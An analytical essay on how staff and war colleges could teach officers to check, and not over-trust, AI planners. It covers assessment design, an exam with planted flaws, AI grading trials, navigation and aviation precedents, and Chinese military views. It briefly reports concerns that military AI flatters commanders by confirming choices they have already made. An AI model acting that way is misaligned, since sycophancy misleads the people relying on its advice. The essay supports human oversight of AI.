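South Korea's air force academy expelled a third-year cadet who photographed the questions in an unsupervised "honour exam" and had AI solve them, according to 김 (2026), in *명예 시험 도중 AI로 부정행위 저지른 '사관학교' 생도가 결국 맞닥뜨린 '결말'*. Officers also cheat without AI. Army Times' *Flight school cheating ring ends in second chances for hopeful pilots* (2023) draws on a 212-page Army investigation of more than two dozen trainee pilots in Alabama who had used an altered copy of an official publication that contained the answers to an open-book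 doctrine test. The altered copy was solid evidence of cheating, which a chatbot-written essay seldom provides.

Civilian figures are larger but hard to apply to officers. The Los Angeles Times reports that in a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities, about two thirds had used AI for classwork, and 9 percent of those users admitted using it to cheat. People tend to under-report their own misconduct, and AI use has grown since then. At Alcorn State University, a professor hid a prompt in one class's midterm and caught 32 students relying on AI (Michelle, 2026, *Alcorn State University Professor Catches 32 Students Using AI Chatbots On Midterm*). Nobody has published a comparable count for a staff or war college.

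Colleges can't put off choosing their assessments. They should also be wary of relying on detection, since the Los Angeles Times reports that false accusations are increasing along with cheating.

### AI-free, AI-proof and AI-infused assessment

Woessner wants AI-free checkpoints throughout the year, such as multiple-choice tests, handwritten essays and class discussions, because a single examination at the end gives students too little feedback and comes too late to change how they study. He values the Army War College's oral examination for the same purpose, and says most students pass it but he has seen some fail.

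These checkpoints reward unaided knowledge. MilBench doesn't undermine them as a safeguard against cheating, but it does suggest choosing their questions carefully. A multiple-choice test on doctrine can show that a major did the reading, while an essay on an order that contradicts the commander's stated aim would also show whether she can frame a problem. Neither would show how she responds when an AI's fluent answer contradicts her own, because she takes both without AI.

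Devine and Graham propose a mixture of "AI-proof" and "AI-infused" assessments. An AI-proof assessment may still involve AI, but it requires classroom context, personal experience or applied judgment that they think AI can't supply alone. Students might analyse a crisis as it unfolds and immediately present their findings in a role-playing exercise. They might also brief a "senior leader" in small groups, which takes less faculty time than individual oral examinations. AI may help students prepare for these exercises, but they have to speak for themselves.

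The live presentation provides most of the protection against AI here. Personal context adds little, because a student can type it into a chatbot along with her seminar notes. Depending on what the senior leader asks, such a briefing could reward knowledge, quick thinking or just a confident manner. It would reward the ability to challenge a machine only if the leader asked which of the AI's suggestions the student had rejected, and why.

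AI-infused assessments grade students on work they do with AI. Devine and Graham describe an Army planning agent that gave students feedback on how well they had used it. Such feedback rewards fluency. An officer who judged the agent's suggestions poor and planned with her colleagues instead might score badly for a good decision. A fairer marking scheme would give her as much credit for setting the agent aside as for using it well, provided she could justify her choice.

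### Prompt logs and AI grading

Lacey's prompt lists also reward fluency, because they leave out what students did with the answers. In Small Wars Journal, Anthony Joyce, who runs digital education at the Command and General Staff College, proposes that teachers grade the whole conversation between student and AI, much as a mathematics teacher asks pupils to show their work. The transcript would show whether the student questioned a doubtful figure or pasted it into the plan. However, students who know that teachers look for challenges to the AI will put some in. A teacher would still have to judge whether each objection was right, which is hard when nobody knows in advance where the AI went wrong.

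Joyce argues for trying AI on grading before targeting, and cites a test of Athena, an assistant built at the college. Athena graded fifty examinations that faculty had already graded, and its grades were within five percentage points of the teacher's on 84 percent of them. The differences averaged 2.6 points, with a standard deviation of 3.7.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much the teachers' own grades varied. If their standard deviation was also about 3.7 points, which is possible when most officers get similar marks, a program that ignored the essays and gave everyone the class average would match the teachers about as well as Athena did. Five points can also matter a great deal, because on the Army War College's scale a B is 84 and a failing B-minus is 80.

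Joyce and his colleagues then had Athena simulate fifty teachers of five types, such as strict, lenient and devoted to doctrine, and ran it on two language models to get a hundred opinions. Joyce argues that disagreement among the simulated teachers teaches people to ask about uncertainty. But the designers told them to disagree, so much of the spread comes from the instructions. Differences between the two models are more informative. Athena's most useful result may have been showing that some examination questions contradicted their marking schemes, a problem that students had complained about and the college could fix.

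AI grading gives practice in challenging a machine mainly to teachers, which has some value because many of them are serving officers. But the trial with fifty examinations didn't test how well they do it. The teachers had graded the papers before Athena did, so the trial couldn't show whether a teacher who saw a wrong grade from Athena would correct it or move towards it. DVIDS reports that GARF, another of the college's tools, is 90 to 95 percent accurate, but that figure doesn't show whether teachers would correct its errors either. One of GARF's designers sensibly tells instructors to treat its output as a resource and not as definitive.

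### An examination with planted flaws

A college that wants officers to catch a machine's mistakes could test that skill directly. Each student would receive ten short plans from an AI planner, with maps, tide tables and movement data. Four of the plans might contain one serious flaw each, and the other six none. The student would accept or reject each plan and explain why.

The flaws should resemble mistakes that planners make. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* identifies calculation and geography as weaknesses of Donovan, so one plan for the port might contain an impossible movement time and another might land troops on a beach that floods. Other plans should contain no false statements but leave out the risk of disease or achieve something the commander didn't ask for. These plans are harder to write and probably more important, since software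 will get better at arithmetic.

A simple score is the share of flawed plans a student catches minus the share of sound plans she rejects. A student who accepts every plan scores zero, as does one who rejects every plan. A student who catches three of the four flawed plans and rejects one of the six sound ones scores 0.75 minus 0.17, or 0.58. The college should report both shares and the difference, because the value of her doubt in practice depends on how often the planner is right. She should get credit for a catch only if she identifies the flaw, since otherwise a lucky guess would count.

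The hardest part would be agreeing which plans are sound. Several experienced planners should check every plan beforehand without knowing which ones have planted flaws, and the examiners should drop any plan the planners can't agree on. Students will sometimes find a real mistake that all the planners missed, and the examiners should give them credit and correct the marking.

Ten plans are too few to justify failing anyone, because catching one more flaw changes the score by 0.25. They would be more useful for comparing classes or teaching methods, especially if different students got different plans. Varying the plans would also make it harder to pass answers on to next year's class. The number of flaws should vary between exams, and occasionally be zero, so that students don't learn to look for exactly four.

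The college could tell a random half of the students that a human staff wrote the plans, to separate deference to machines from ordinary trust in a well-written plan. If students accepted more of the flawed plans when they thought AI had written them, that would be evidence of the "strange type of deference" that Woessner noticed. If the label made no difference, the college would do better to teach students to check any plan than to warn them about AI.

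Students in an examination know they are looking for mistakes, so instructors should also occasionally put a flawed recommendation into an ordinary planning exercise and explain it afterwards. If they did this often, students would look for the planted flaw in every exercise.

A language model might pass this examination too, particularly the parts where the flaw is an arithmetic error. The college should find out by giving the same plans to several models. If one caught flaws that most majors missed and didn't flag any in the sound plans, staffs should use it as a second check, and instructors could spend more time on the flaws it didn't catch.

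## How schooling could shape officers' later deference

An exam with planted flaws would show what an officer can do when she graduates, but a college also needs to know what she will do two years later, on a real staff, when the AI planner has been right for a month and the general wants a plan by six. The evidence that such teaching lasts that long is thin, though Lacey and Woessner both write as though theirs will.

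### From the classroom to the headquarters

A course could affect how readily an officer later defers to an AI planner by shaping how far she trusts it at first, whether she can check its plans, and which choices she expects to have to explain. She learns the last mostly through grading. If students must write a paragraph whenever they override the planner but nothing when they accept its advice, they learn that accepting is safe. After graduation, the officer writes procedures for her staff and rates the captains and majors under her, so her habits can become theirs.

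The evidence is strongest for the ability to check, which tends to come with knowledge of the subject. Some evidence on initial trust comes from the Berlin students whose automated aid failed early, but that experiment lasted only hours. Evidence about justification is much weaker. Feedback from the planning agent that Devine and Graham describe could teach students that they need an excuse to set it aside, but Devine and Graham don't report what those students did after the course.

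The idea that graduates spread their habits is plausible but mostly untested. The closest parallel is the work of Navy navigators. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* (2026), navigators trained in the course are responsible for training bridge officers and mentoring junior watchstanders. One graduate's habits can therefore reach a whole bridge team. But this describes the navigators' duties and doesn't show how much others adopt their habits.

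None of the published accounts of AI courses at the American staff and war colleges follows graduates into their units. The Navy's experience with ship-driving training suggests how hard this would be. After the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with another ship in 2017, the Navy began to triple the hours of ship-driving training in surface officers' first three years. *Navy Readiness*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Navy had no adequate way to evaluate the change. Senior Navy officials said it could take 16 years or more to know whether the training had made commanding officers better at driving ships.

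The auditors found a hint that skills learned in school can fade. According to Navy Times' *Watchdog* (2019), some students who had just finished their classes outperformed officers with more than a year at sea. The officers at sea may have lost skills, or they may have taken a worse course. Only testing the same people twice would show which.

Sixteen years is too long for a study of AI planners, because the Secretary of War wants new models in use within 30 days of release. A college could get results sooner by testing graduates on new sets of flawed and sound plans after six months and again after two years. It would also have to test officers who had not taken the course. Officers who volunteer for an AI elective probably already differ from their classmates, so the fairest comparison would come from an oversubscribed elective that assigned places by lottery.

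### How a reliable planner wears doubt away

Suppose an officer reviews 100 AI recommendations, each with an independent one-in-50 chance of being flawed. The chance that she sees no flawed recommendations is 0.98 to the 100th power, or 13 percent. If only one in 200 is flawed, the chance of seeing none rises to 61 percent. At ten recommendations a day, she would reach 100 in two working weeks.

She also has to notice the flaws she encounters. If a share r of the recommendations is flawed and she notices a share c of those, her chance of noticing no flaws in 100 recommendations is (1 − rc)¹⁰⁰.

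| Flawed recommendations | Notices every flaw | Notices half | Notices one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| 1 in 50 | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 78% | 95% |

The less an officer checks an AI planner's work, the more reliable it looks to her. If the planner errs once in 20 recommendations and she notices only one flaw in ten, she is as likely to see a clean record as if she caught every error and the planner erred only once in 200. Carrying out a plan exposes some errors, as when a convoy reaches a collapsed bridge, but staffs never carry out most of the plans they consider.

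How long a course's warning about AI lasts depends partly on how much experience it is based on. Suppose a course leaves an officer expecting one flawed recommendation in ten, about as confidently as if she had seen 20 and found two bad. If she then sees 100 more recommendations and notices nothing wrong, simply pooling the evidence gives two flaws in 120, so she now expects one in 60. If she had instead worked through 100 recommendations at college and found ten flaws, she would still expect one in 20. These numbers are invented, but they show why an opening lecture on hallucination won't keep an officer wary for long once she is using a planner that works.

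Some of this fading is healthy. If the planner really is right 199 times in 200, an officer who still expects one flaw in ten will probably reject good plans. However, a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. A planner with a 3 percent error rate still has about a 5 percent chance of producing 100 sound recommendations in a row, so an officer who has seen such a run can't confidently rule out an error rate that high.

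The record may also come from easier conditions. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a fictional crisis in which an AI system called ARGUS has correctly predicted cyber-attacks and guided destroyers towards drone swarms for a week. It then recommends lethal fire over the Baltic, where jamming prevents the duty officer from checking with troops on the ground. A new colleague tells her that ARGUS was almost always right in training. The scene is invented and so proves nothing, but the colleague makes a believable mistake in treating success in exercises as evidence about a decision that might start a war.

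The Berlin students who had seen the aid fail kept checking it even as their trust recovered, which is encouraging. Nobody knows whether this would last for months. If it does, colleges should care less about officers' attitudes and more about fixed routines, such as comparing every movement time with the planning tables. A headquarters could also renew the experience by planting a flaw in each of its exercises, so that officers would meet one every few months and not have to rely on what they remembered from college.

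### Tools, tempo and command climate

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the course hardly matters, and that officers defer because of the tool they use, the pace of work and what their commander rewards.

There is good evidence that design matters. In the meal experiment, designs that made people think first reduced over-reliance without any course. Tempo also matters because it limits how much officers can check. Suppose an AI planner makes 60 recommendations in a twelve-hour shift and a proper check takes 20 minutes. An officer who did nothing else could check 36 of them. Training could help her choose which 36, but she would still have to accept the other 24 on trust or hold up the plan.

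Workload may also have contributed to the Navy's 2017 collisions. The destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain each collided with another ship that summer, and 17 sailors died in the two accidents. The Navy's review found that seamanship and navigation compete with other duties for officers' time and attention, the Associated Press (2018) reported. It also found gaps in teaching and testing. Some commanding officers later told government auditors that they had to teach skills that formal training should have covered, such as driving a ship in crowded waters. Officers' workload aboard ship makes those gaps harder to fill.

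Command climate currently favours using AI. The Secretary of War has ordered officials to measure how much people use it, and Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) quotes his view that AI tools offer "boundless opportunities to increase efficiency". A major whose commander reads usage figures every month has a reason to consult the AI planner and perhaps to be seen agreeing with it. The figures don't record whether she was right to reject the planner's advice.

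These pressures probably explain more of an officer's behaviour on an ordinary day than a course she took two years ago. Researchers could test this by checking whether the way officers treat the planner varies more with their headquarters, which would point to climate, or with the course they took, which would point to schooling.

Still, schooling can affect climate, because war college graduates become the colonels and generals who set deadlines and decide which tools to buy. A chief of staff who had seen an AI planner fail at college could require a human calculation for every critical figure, which would affect people who never took her course. In the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men*, Jonathan Kwik likewise proposes both better design and better training to counter military AI that flatters its users. Teaching war college students to run an AI-assisted staff may therefore matter as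 much as teaching them to use AI themselves.

### The return of the sextant

Armed forces have tried before to keep a skill that a machine had made unnecessary. Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position by using a sextant to measure the height of the sun, moon or stars above the horizon. Satellite positioning (GPS) made it look obsolete. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), a Navy account, says that officer training programmes at civilian universities stopped teaching it in 2000 and the US Naval Academy dropped it in 2006. The academy brought it back in summer 2015 at the direction of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer. The Navy's reasons included the risk of cyber-attack and of more ordinary faults such as electrical failure.

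The Naval Academy brought back only a little celestial navigation. Third-year midshipmen got three hours of theory within a larger navigation course, with slides, homework and tests. In Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015), an instructor said the academy was "baby-stepping it". In the 1990s, midshipmen had taken sextant readings and entered up to 20 figures for each calculation. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, pointed out that the new syllabus left out the main work of a celestial navigator. Students might remember that the skill existed, but they could hardly have used it to navigate a ship home.

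The Navy has since gone much further. In 2017, according to GeoGarage's *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation* (2025), it restored basic celestial navigation to the training of junior surface officers and quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who help navigate. The course for ships' navigators grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven. The commander of the surface fleet has also ordered all ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean crossings. That order probably matters most, because it makes officers practise at sea, where they would otherwise forget the skill.

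The navigators' course starts with paper charts and hand methods, then moves on to the electronic system. Its supervisor, Walter O'Donnell, says this lets a graduate look at the screen and say, "that doesn't look right". Woessner makes nearly the same argument for mastery, but it works better in navigation, because a star sight gives the navigator a second position from a source independent of GPS. A staff officer who plans the port operation by hand also gets a second opinion, but she has no independent source to show which plan is right.

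Some evidence suggests the effort worked. In 2022 the amphibious assault ship USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii towards San Diego by celestial navigation, according to DVIDS's *Stars Guide Essex Home* (2022). O'Donnell says graduates brag about covering 3,000 miles without GPS. The Navy credits the longer course with a 17 percent rise in graduation and pass rates among enlisted students. The voyages show that trained crews can navigate without GPS, while the higher pass rates mainly show that students did better with two more weeks of instruction. The Navy doesn't report whether graduates catch more errors on their electronic displays than other officers do.

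Keeping the skill also takes a lot of time. Two navigators quoted in the Libertarian Institute's *Back to Basics* (2025) did the calculations by hand on one voyage. They had to be on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day, and the arithmetic took three or four of those hours. They suggest that others use the Navy's STELLA software for the arithmetic. Navigators would still read the sky themselves, which is the part that needs independent observation. Staff colleges could similarly have students frame the problem and estimate the critical figures themselves while software formats the order.

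### Flying by hand

Airline pilots have a similar problem, since an autopilot flies most of a normal flight. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert after an analysis found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert, which was not binding, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable and to cover this in training and company policy.

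Whether it changed much is unclear. In 2016 the inspector general of the Department of Transportation reported that the regulator lacked a good way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, and hadn't ensured that airlines' training focused enough on this skill. A college would have the same problem if it encouraged officers to plan without AI but never counted how often they did.

An experiment from the same period suggests that automation threatens thinking skills more than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still handle the aircraft and scan the instruments, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had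 failed. The sample was small, but the finding is relevant to officers because planning a campaign is much more like keeping track of an aircraft's position than like handling its controls.

Both precedents concern skill, and neither measured deference. An officer who can make her own plan may still accept the AI planner's because the hour is late.

### Whether cautious officers would lose

The most serious objection to teaching doubt is that an enemy may not share it. If a Chinese staff accepts its AI planner's advice in minutes while an American staff spends an hour checking, the American plan may be better but arrive too late. Devine and Graham write that the military that best integrates AI may decide future wars, and they warn schools against skepticism so strong that it turns officers away from the technology. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*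 (Annett and Giordano, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, believes the department has used too little AI and must now spread it quickly.

The strength of this objection depends on how much harm errors do. Suppose a fast staff makes a decision every two hours and 80 percent are sound, while a careful staff takes three hours and gets 90 percent right. In a day, the fast staff averages 9.6 sound decisions and 2.4 flawed ones, and the careful staff averages 7.2 and 0.8. The fast staff does better overall as long as a flawed decision does less than one and a half times as much harm as a sound one does good.

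Officers should act quickly on the AI planner's advice when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, such as sending a supply convoy by the second-best road. They should check more carefully when one mistake could wreck the operation, such as landing on a beach that floods, or could widen the war. A good course would teach officers to tell these cases apart. Its graduates could then accept most of the planner's advice within minutes and use the time they save to check the advice that carries serious risk.

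Armies have also suffered from trusting equipment too early. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes the British tanks of 1916, most of which broke down, got stuck in the mud or went forward without a real plan for using them alongside other arms. American troops in Vietnam got the M16 rifle with little training and no cleaning kits, and rifles jammed in firefights. Both weapons became valuable later. The examples support learning a tool's faults before battle more than waiting, and Lacey could fairly reply that officers would learn those faults by using AI heavily in the classroom.

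### What Chinese military writers say about commanders and AI

The competitive argument often assumes that China's officers will trust their machines more, and Chinese purchasing records give this some support. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, and found requests for decision-support systems at every level from targeting to strategy. It concludes that the PLA sees such systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. But many requests were for small, short projects, and the records don't show whether the resulting tools worked or whether commanders used them.

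In public at least, Chinese military writers argue against handing decisions over to AI. On New Year's Eve 2024, an article in the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces, said that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Another PLA Daily article, which an American war college could assign with few changes, warned of AI sycophancy. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports the article's concern that a model could confirm a choice the commander had already made and ignore the alternatives.

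Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted the newspaper's articles that explicitly gave the human commander the final say over AI, or responsibility for the decision. Their number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so the share making this point grew only a little. Lim found the articles by searching for phrases, not by judging each one closely. He stresses that an official newspaper shows what the institution is willing to say, not what officers privately believe.

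Writers in specialist journals are somewhat more candid. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) studied 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. Many writers doubted the systems were trustworthy enough for war, and some feared they could start or escalate one. They also worried that operators who distrusted a system would use it badly or not at all, which is the danger Devine and Graham see in teaching too much doubt. The writers tended to believe the United States was ahead. Another study from the same Georgetown research centre, CSET, found that Chinese experts often overestimate American military AI, and compared this to Cold War fears of a "missile gap". Each side may be hurrying partly because it imagines the other trusts its AI more.

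Official statements also serve a diplomatic purpose. In March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman condemned giving AI too much influence over decisions in war, as reported in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. He was answering a question about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, so he had good reason to sound cautious.

China's leaders may rely on AI more than their military writers recommend. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, whom Lim describes as the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. Lim suggests that Xi Jinping may hope AI can make up for the commanders Xi has removed. But officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to overstate their units' readiness, and a planning system that uses their reports will repeat the exaggeration. Lim found no article in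 the newspaper that made this connection. He thinks the problem is much smaller for systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines.

If Lim is right, the competitive argument is weaker for campaign planning, which staff colleges teach, than for finding and hitting targets. American planners face a milder version of the same problem. If Army officers are still as used to certifying false information as Wong and Gerras found, an AI planner that uses their readiness reports may also overstate how well prepared units are. Officers who have filled in those reports will know which entries to doubt.
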